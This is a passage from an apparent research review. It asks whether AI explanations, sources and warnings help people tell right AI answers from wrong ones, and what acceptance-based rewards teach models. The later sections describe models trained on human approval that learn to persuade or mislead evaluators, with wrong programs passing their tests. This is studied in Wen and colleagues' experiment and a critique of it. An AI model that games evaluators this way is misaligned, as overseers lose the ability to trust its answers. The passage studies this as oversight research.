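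Fernandes and colleagues report only total scores, so H and F are unknown. A person who scores six may have accepted all five right answers and corrected one wrong one, or accepted four and corrected two. The low scores therefore don't necessarily contradict the relatively high d′ that Palod and colleagues found for reasoning traces in their JEE-Bench experiment.

Cohen and colleagues showed people an AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. The explanation raised confidence but not accuracy, and there is little sign that this average hides opposite changes on right and wrong answers. The researchers analysed 206 judgements in which the person had first disagreed with the AI. The AI was right in 108 of them, and people accepted its answer 70 times before the explanation and 67 times after it. The AI was wrong in the other 98, and people gave the correct answer 33 times at both stages.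 With only 27 participants, the experiment can't rule out a substantial shift in either direction.

### Sources, contradictions and citations

Sources had a different effect from explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, sources raised H by four percentage points and lowered F by eight. The average d′ rose by 0.38 (approximate 95% interval 0.16 to 0.60) while c hardly changed, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious.

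The improvement was largest when people opened the links, which they did only about a quarter of the time:

| Sources | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Provided but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

This suggests that reading the sources helped people, although more careful people may also have been more likely to open them. Even those who opened a source accepted most of the wrong answers. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so a wrong answer would often conflict with them. Sources would probably help less in a system that cites irrelevant or unreliable pages.

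Explanations weakened the benefit of sources. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised H by 6.5 points and F by 8.7, so they missed more of Theta's mistakes. They also opened the links slightly less often with an explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers revealed the mistake by contradicting themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

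The lower figure is close to the 73.2% of wrong answers that people accepted without any explanation, so contradictions seem mainly to have cancelled the extra acceptance that explanations otherwise produced. It isn't clear that contradictions would help people tell right answers from wrong ones in general, because none of the explanations for right answers contained one. People might also reject a right answer if its explanation contained a careless contradiction. The comparison also rests on three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

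Law, Li and colleagues (2026) separate right and wrong claims more fully in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, a study of chatbots that analyse website traffic. They developed citations that show the steps and results behind a number. For example, if the chatbot claims that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandoned their shopping carts, the citation shows that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 points.

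In the first experiment, 90 people rated ten claims, all of them correct, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with the program code and its output, and 2.55 with citations. Because none of the claims were wrong, these ratings can't show whether the explanations helped people tell right claims from wrong ones.

The second experiment, with another 90 people, included four wrong claims among the ten:

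| What people saw | Average rating of right claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Citations produced by far the largest separation, but the interface also marked each wrong claim and the conflicting figure in red. These marks were always correct, so people could have rated every claim accurately without reading the steps. The experiment can't show how much the citations would have helped without the red marks.

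The code condition is more informative because nothing marked the errors. Compared with no explanation, code raised the average rating of right claims by 1.3 points and lowered that of wrong claims by 1.6, and both differences are well beyond chance. Some errors were easy to find, such as a ratio given as over 2,000 when the correct figure was 1,844. Others took more skill to find, such as code that failed to select users of the right age. Even with the code, people were on average undecided about the wrong claims. All of them had jobs related to data analysis, so the result may not apply to other users, and a rating is not the same as a decision to act on a claim.

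### Warnings that also reduce acceptance of right answers

An aid that lowers F may only make people more sceptical, in which case H falls too. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. Each of the 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. The researchers planned for good and bad advice to be equally common.

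All the advice included an explanation. One group saw nothing else, and a second also saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A third saw red and pink highlighting on words that the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group's advice left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the LSAT questions when it conflicted with their first answer.

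| What people saw | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three additions reduced the adoption of wrong advice, so they would all count as successes if over-reliance were the only measure. But highlighting reduced the adoption of right advice by 14 points and wrong advice by 18, so people mostly became more reluctant to switch. Leaving out the answer did better, reducing the adoption of right advice by eight points and wrong advice by 19, but neither the fall for right advice nor the change in d′ is clearly different from zero.

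The disclaimer is the exception, because people who saw it adopted more right advice and less wrong advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that it improved appropriate reliance on this task, based on a rise in the ratio of the two adoption rates from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This ratio is H/F for the disagreements, and it usually rises when people simply become stricter. The p-values also seem to be one-sided, since the paper reports 0.5 where two groups have the same rate. The published totals imply that each group had only about 50 disagreements with right advice and 120 with wrong advice. These counts give the 0.44 rise in d′ an approximate 95% interval from −0.15 to 1.04.

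It is also unclear how the disclaimer would help, because the same sentence appeared under every answer and could not show which ones were wrong. It might have prompted people to check more carefully, but if so, the effect did not recur with the jars. The disclaimer reduced the use of helpful advice from 80% to 74% and of unhelpful advice from 61% to 53%, counting people as using the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

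People were much less likely to use the advice when it left out the final estimate for a jar. The share who moved towards helpful advice at all fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. People had to do the last calculation themselves, and many probably decided it wasn't worth the effort.

### The results side by side

The table lists H and F for each study, or the nearest equivalent where a study does not report them. The intervals are approximate because they do not account for differences between people or between questions.

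| Study and comparison | AI accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: adding explanations | 50% | Accepted: 70% → 79% | Accepted: 73% → 80% | d′ +0.06 (−0.16 to 0.28) |
| Kim and colleagues: adding sources | 50% | Accepted: 73% → 77% | Accepted: 81% → 73% | d′ +0.38 (0.16 to 0.60) |
| Kim and colleagues: contradictory instead of consistent explanations | Wrong answers only | Not tested | Accepted: 83% → 70% | Unknown |
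| Marusich and colleagues: adding explanations | About 70% | Acceptance rose | Acceptance rose at least as much in some groups | Possibly worse (exploratory) |
| Steyvers and colleagues: long explanation instead of a short phrase | 50–63% | Confidence rose overall | Confidence rose overall | AUC 0.57 → 0.54; evidence favours no change |
| Fernandes and colleagues: adding summaries | 50% | Not separated | Not separated | AUC for own answers 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) |
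| Fernandes and colleagues: adding full traces | 50% | Not separated | Not separated | AUC for own answers −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.02) |
| Cohen and colleagues: adding explanations to visual puzzles, in stages | 52% | Accepted: 65% → 62% | Corrected: 34% → 34% | No detectable change |
| Cohen and colleagues: adding ChatGPT-5 explanations to LSAT questions | 60% | Accepted: 63% → 89% | Corrected: 28% → 48% | Better; 20 people per group |
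| Law and colleagues: adding code | 60% | Rating: 1.11 → 2.40 | Rating: 1.63 → 0.03 | Better |
| Law and colleagues: adding citations and red error marks | 60% | Rating: 1.11 → 2.79 | Rating: 1.63 → −2.17 | Better, but the marks revealed the errors |
| Bo and colleagues: adding a disclaimer (LSAT) | About 50% | Adopted: 66% → 71% | Adopted: 56% → 44% | d′ +0.44 (−0.15 to 1.04) |
| Bo and colleagues: highlighting uncertain words (LSAT) | About 50% | Adopted: 66% → 52% | Adopted: 56% → 38% | d′ +0.09 (−0.49 to 0.68) |
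| Bo and colleagues: leaving out the answer (LSAT) | About 50% | Adopted: 66% → 58% | Adopted: 56% → 37% | d′ +0.27 (−0.31 to 0.86) |

### Do explanations help only when people can check the answer?

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offered an explanation for such mixed results before most of these experiments took place. Fok and Weld argue that explanations let a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that the explanations help the person verify the answer.

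The main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route. They can then accept the answers that pass and focus on the rest. Even here, the check can confirm the AI's answer but cannot refute it, because a faulty route does not prove that the maze has no solution.

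Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let the reader check the AI's answer. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a hotel review fake shows what influenced the AI, but the reader still can't tell whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld therefore think it matters little, for individual decisions, whether an explanation faithfully reflects the AI's reasoning. A drawn route that the reader can check is just as useful if the AI found it in some other way.

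The evidence offered for the proposal is 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In three more, they did outperform both, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, the explanations allowed verification, and people working with the AI outperformed both.

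This pattern is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers classified the explanations after the results were known. It also depends on how explanations of LSAT questions are classified. Fok and Weld list Bansal and colleagues' written explanations as not allowing verification, although a reader can check an argument about a logic question by following its steps. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, people given ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions scored 72.5% with an AI that was right 60% of the time. The researchers had asked the model to comment on every answer option, which may have made the options easier to compare.

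The same team found a different pattern in a separate experiment on visual puzzles with 100 people. People who saw explanations from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 84.2% of right answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. It may be harder to check a verbal description of shapes against a picture than an argument against a text. That would fit the proposal, but the two experiments also differed in the model used and the quality of its explanations.

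Researchers need to measure how verifiable an explanation is before they see whether it helps, because otherwise they could easily call it verifiable just because it helped. They could tell a separate group of people that some explanations contain an error, then record how often and how quickly people find the error.

The results for sources and code support the proposal, because both gave people something to compare with the AI's claim. But giving people a way to check doesn't ensure that they use it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. Checking also takes time. When people saw a wrong answer without an explanation, they spent an average of 1.39 minutes on the question with sources and 0.89 minutes without them.

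However, people can get better at telling right answers from wrong ones without being able to verify the answers. Wording that matched the model's confidence had this effect in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, although a phrase such as "I am not sure" contains nothing to check. The wording did not help people answer more questions correctly, so the result is compatible with the proposal, which concerns performance on the task. But a reliable signal of doubt could be enough for an evaluator who only accepts or rejects answers.

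Other evidence is too uncertain to count against the proposal. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighted words may have helped people choose when to switch, and two-sided explanations may have helped the non-experts studied by Palod and colleagues, but neither improvement is well established. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, partial verdicts gave people no way to verify a price and showed no sign of helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

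The standard Fok and Weld use also makes many explanations look less useful than they might be. An explanation can improve people's discrimination without making them more accurate than the AI, especially when the AI is so accurate that people with moderate discrimination gain almost nothing by rejecting its answers. A study could therefore find no advantage over the AI even if the explanation had doubled people's d′. To test the proposal, researchers would need to vary how easily people can check the same answers, and to compare H and F as well as the final score.

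## When accepting more is the right response

Explanations that only make people agree more can still improve their decisions. Someone who is right less often than the AI can make fewer mistakes by following it more, even if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Whether that is a good outcome depends on what the person is there to do.

### When the AI is more accurate than the person

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of people who form their own judgement and then see the AI's. Let u be the person's accuracy alone. When the two disagree, let h be the share of right AI verdicts that the person adopts and f the share of wrong ones. (These rates cover only disagreements, so they differ from H and F.) The formula assumes yes-or-no questions, unrelated mistakes, and people who never abandon an answer that the AI shares:

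Accuracy with advice = up + u(1 − p)(1 − f) + (1 − u)ph

The first term covers cases in which both are right. In the second, the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and in the third, the person is wrong and adopts right advice. Rearranging gives:

Accuracy with advice = u + (1 − u)ph − u(1 − p)f

If an explanation raises h and f by the same amount, Δ, accuracy changes by Δ × [(1 − u)p − u(1 − p)], which simplifies to Δ(p − u). Accepting more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, therefore improves accuracy whenever the AI is more accurate than the person (p > u), and the gain grows with the difference between them.

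In the hotel-review study, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If people switched to the AI's verdict in an additional 10% of cases, regardless of whether it was right, their accuracy would rise by 3.6 percentage points. On the book reviews, where people scored 88% and the AI 84%, the same increase in switching would lower accuracy by 0.4 points.

Across the ten datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right 77% of the time. Out of 100 decisions, people first disagreed with the AI in about 21 where it was right and 13 where it was wrong. At the switching rates given earlier (34% and 20%), advice corrected about seven mistakes and introduced about three. Always following the AI would have corrected 21 and introduced 13, a net gain of eight instead of four or five.

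Berger and colleagues sorted people by their accuracy without advice and found no systematic difference between the best and worst performers in how readily they accepted the AI's advice, even though the worst performers had the most to gain from it. An explanation that made the worst performers more willing to follow an accurate AI would help them, even if it left their d′ unchanged.

### Combining independent judgements

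Berger and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't depend on people's ability to judge advice. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's verdict. The researchers simulated this by combining recorded judgements from people who had worked without AI.

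The tree was more accurate than a person with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Part of this gain comes from extra labour, because the tree needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

The tree outperforms advice mostly because the AI's answer prevails more often, while discrimination between right and wrong AI answers is nearly the same. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and in 53% when it was wrong. These rates imply a discrimination (d′) of about 0.5 and a criterion (c) of about −0.3, compared with 0.4 and +0.6 for people who received advice. Compared with those people, the tree was right 10.4 points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. That is close to what blanket acceptance would produce, and it improves overall accuracy because the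 AI is usually right.

By these averages, the tree is about as accurate as always following the AI, but it catches about six of the AI's mistakes in every 100 decisions.

The comparison with explained advice is less convincing than it looks. Berger and colleagues count the tree as better in 11 of 16 conditions, but those 11 include the three in which people never saw an AI verdict. Of the other eight, only the skin cancer result has a 95% interval that excludes zero.

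The tree did worse in three conditions, all from the hotel-review study, where the second person was barely better than chance. It lost by the most, six points, to people who saw the AI's verdict with a statement of its accuracy. The statement probably helped by making them follow the AI more. This is a good example of a case where accepting every verdict is the right response.

### What an evaluator adds by deferring

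An evaluator who accepts every AI answer is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. That may suit a person who just wants the best answer, but it is no use to an organisation that pays someone to catch the AI's errors.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary procedure called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. When the AI is strong and mostly truthful, this judge is more accurate than a weak judge who tries to check, even though the procedure provides no oversight. The judge would still believe the AI if it became less truthful.

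Deferring to the AI more often can also do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Suppose it is k times as harmful. On the averages above, extra switching then helps only if 21 is greater than 13k, so k must be below about 1.6. In the hotel-review study, where the AI's advantage was much larger, k could be as high as 6.4 if people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. In programming, accepting a security flaw may do far more than six times as much harm as rejecting a sound code change, which loses some time.

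Deferring to the AI also requires someone to know that it is more accurate on that kind of answer. Finding this out takes people or tests that can detect the AI's mistakes, and evaluators who always defer provide no evidence about those mistakes.

### "Answer if I know, otherwise defer"

Researchers on scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In an influential study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people conversing with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

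In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and doubt this explanation. On factual exam questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The pattern recurred in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

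The evidence for this is indirect, since people may also have longer conversations about questions they find hard. But the strategy would beat both the person alone and the model alone, even if nobody examined the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 70. The table shows the results with three invented models.

| Model | Right where the person knows (of 30) | Right elsewhere (of 70) | Model alone | Person with model | Model's mistakes caught |
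|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 24 | 49 | 73% | 79% | 6 of 27 |
| Stronger | 29 | 63 | 92% | 93% | 1 of 8 |
| Strongest | 30 | 67 | 97% | 97% | 0 of 3 |

The person helps only on questions where they know the answer and the model gets it wrong. As models improve, such questions disappear, and the remaining mistakes are on questions the person can't answer. The strategy therefore stops working in the situation that scalable oversight is meant to address. An experiment with a weak model could make the strategy look like successful oversight.

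### Two experiments with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. On their own, most participants could do little better than guess. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that people's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the model's 75%. The model's answer was wrong in 192 of the conversations, and people gave the right answer in 72 of these. These figures imply that people followed about 82% of the model's right answers and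 62% of its wrong ones. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they lost more accuracy by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both options made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not detectably more accurate overall. These people also moved less towards the model's answer in general, with no significant evidence that the difference depended on whether the answer was right. The arguments may therefore have made people more sceptical of the model's answers, whether right or wrong, rather than better at telling them apart.

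The main experiment gave evaluators much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

Accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. The guidance was not very good, since experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

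After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong. Many treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as support for the model. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so the research provided some useful information. But an evaluator who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as evidence accumulates.

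Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Everyone saw the AI's answer before doing any research, so the experiment cannot show how much seeing it first contributed. The model got only 12 questions wrong, and online sources may have been unusually misleading on those topics. Still, the result suggests that time and access to sources may not be enough for non-experts to catch a usually reliable model's mistakes.

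### What acceptance rewards in training

A person who defers to an accurate AI may make better decisions, but their verdicts can be a poor guide for training the next model. The derivation below is original to this report, though parts of it have published counterparts.

Suppose a developer gives a model a reward of 1 for each answer an evaluator accepts and 0 for each one the evaluator rejects. A right answer gets H on average and a wrong one gets F, so the incentive to be right is the acceptance gap, H − F. In the invented example where explanations raised F from 40% to 70%, this incentive falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

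The model can also get more reward by changing how it explains its answers. If its accuracy stays the same, the average reward for a style of explanation is the agreement rate, pH + (1 − p)F, which rises whether the explanations inform evaluators or only persuade them. The table applies this formula to both invented examples.

| Style | Incentive to be right (H − F) | Average reward at 50% accuracy | At 80% | At 90% |
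|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, no explanation | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| First example, explanation A | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.64 | 0.695 |
| First example, explanation B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Second example, without explanations | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Second example, with explanations | 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.90 | 0.925 |

At 80% accuracy, explanations A and B earn the same reward, although only A helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. At lower accuracy B earns more, so the incentive to persuade is strongest on tasks the model often gets wrong. In the second example, a model that is right half the time and uses the persuasive style earns 0.825, more than the 0.80 earned by a model that is always right but gives no explanation.

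The argument depends on three assumptions: the reward depends only on acceptance, the model can change its style without changing its accuracy, and evaluators do not become stricter as they get used to the style. Developers often train on the predictions of a reward model, a second model that imitates human verdicts. In that case, the argument also depends on the reward model reproducing the evaluators' weaknesses.

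Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a similar measure of the incentive to be right. They argue that researchers should assess oversight methods by how much more an AI earns for defending the true answer than for defending the false one, rather than by the judge's accuracy. Their measure uses the difference between the logarithms of the judge's two probabilities, whereas the derivation above uses H − F.

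### Does a smaller gap matter?

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how noisy rewards affect GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on whether H − F is positive. If it is, wrong answers gradually disappear, and a smaller gap only slows this. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. Their experiments with a small model on Python programming tasks showed the predicted reversal at zero.

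GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which can offset a smaller gap. With large groups, the normalized incentive in the second example falls from 0.82 to 0.66 if the model is right half the time. At 90% accuracy it hardly changes (from 0.94 to 0.95), because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap when evaluators accept nearly everything.

Moderate noise can also do little damage in practice. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on programming problems while reversing the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. Reversing 30% of groups, an average gap of 0.40, lowered the final score by about two points. Reversing 40%, a gap of 0.20, lowered it substantially.

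These findings make the fall from 0.40 to 0.25 less alarming, but they don't remove the incentive to persuade. Rad and colleagues' result about the end point assumes fixed error rates, but a model that learns a more persuasive style changes them. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so the model had no lasting weakness to exploit, but the same kind of argument may fool human evaluators every time.

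The gap can also be negative. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, it was −11 points when people saw only the AI's answers to difficult factual questions. A developer who used those verdicts as a reward would have pushed the model towards wrong answers on such questions. When the answers came with sources but no explanations, the gap was about +5 points.

### What weakens the incentive to persuade

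Checking some answers against the truth restores much of the incentive to be right. If a developer checks a share s of the answers and rewards those only for being right, the gap becomes s + (1 − s)(H − F). Checking one answer in five would raise it from 0.25 back to 0.40. But the reward for a persuasive style would shrink by only a fifth, because style still raises the reward on unchecked answers. Where tests or reliable answer keys can grade every answer, a persuasive explanation adds nothing to the reward.

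Comparative ratings help in a different way, because a general willingness to accept has no effect on a forced choice between two answers. In the second example, an evaluator would choose the right answer over the wrong one about 78% of the time if neither had an explanation, and about 79% if both did. But if explanations work by making answers look better, and only the wrong answer has one, the evaluator would choose the right answer only 59% of the time. Comparisons therefore protect against a lenient evaluator, but not against a model whose explanations are more persuasive than its competitor's.

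### The evidence from trained models

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this danger in 2024. F rose by 24 points after training on a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about long passages. With a reward model based on general user preferences, F rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On programming problems, where the reward was for passing two simple tests, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

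For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' error rate by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, the two rises can match only if H, the share of correct programs that evaluators approved, did not change, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. The wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote, and they were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

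This is what the derivation predicts, but a later investigation found serious problems with the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage each question was about. The model in training received only a short opening extract, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model therefore had little basis for preferring right answers. With a gap near zero, the model in training could learn almost nothing except a more convincing style.

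Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings, general user preferences. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In a reply in an online version of the critique, the original researchers defend the missing passages as a realistic picture of people who have no time to check long documents, and add that many developers also have to shorten texts. Evaluators do often lack time, but a developer who wanted accurate answers would have good reason to give the model enough text to find them. The experiment is better evidence about training with a reward that contains almost no information about correctness than about ordinary training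 from human feedback.

The programming result is harder to dismiss. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

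Chandna and colleagues did not show their retrained model's answers to human evaluators, so its effect on F is unknown. A model that is right 72% of the time instead of 49% makes fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining mistakes easier or harder to catch.
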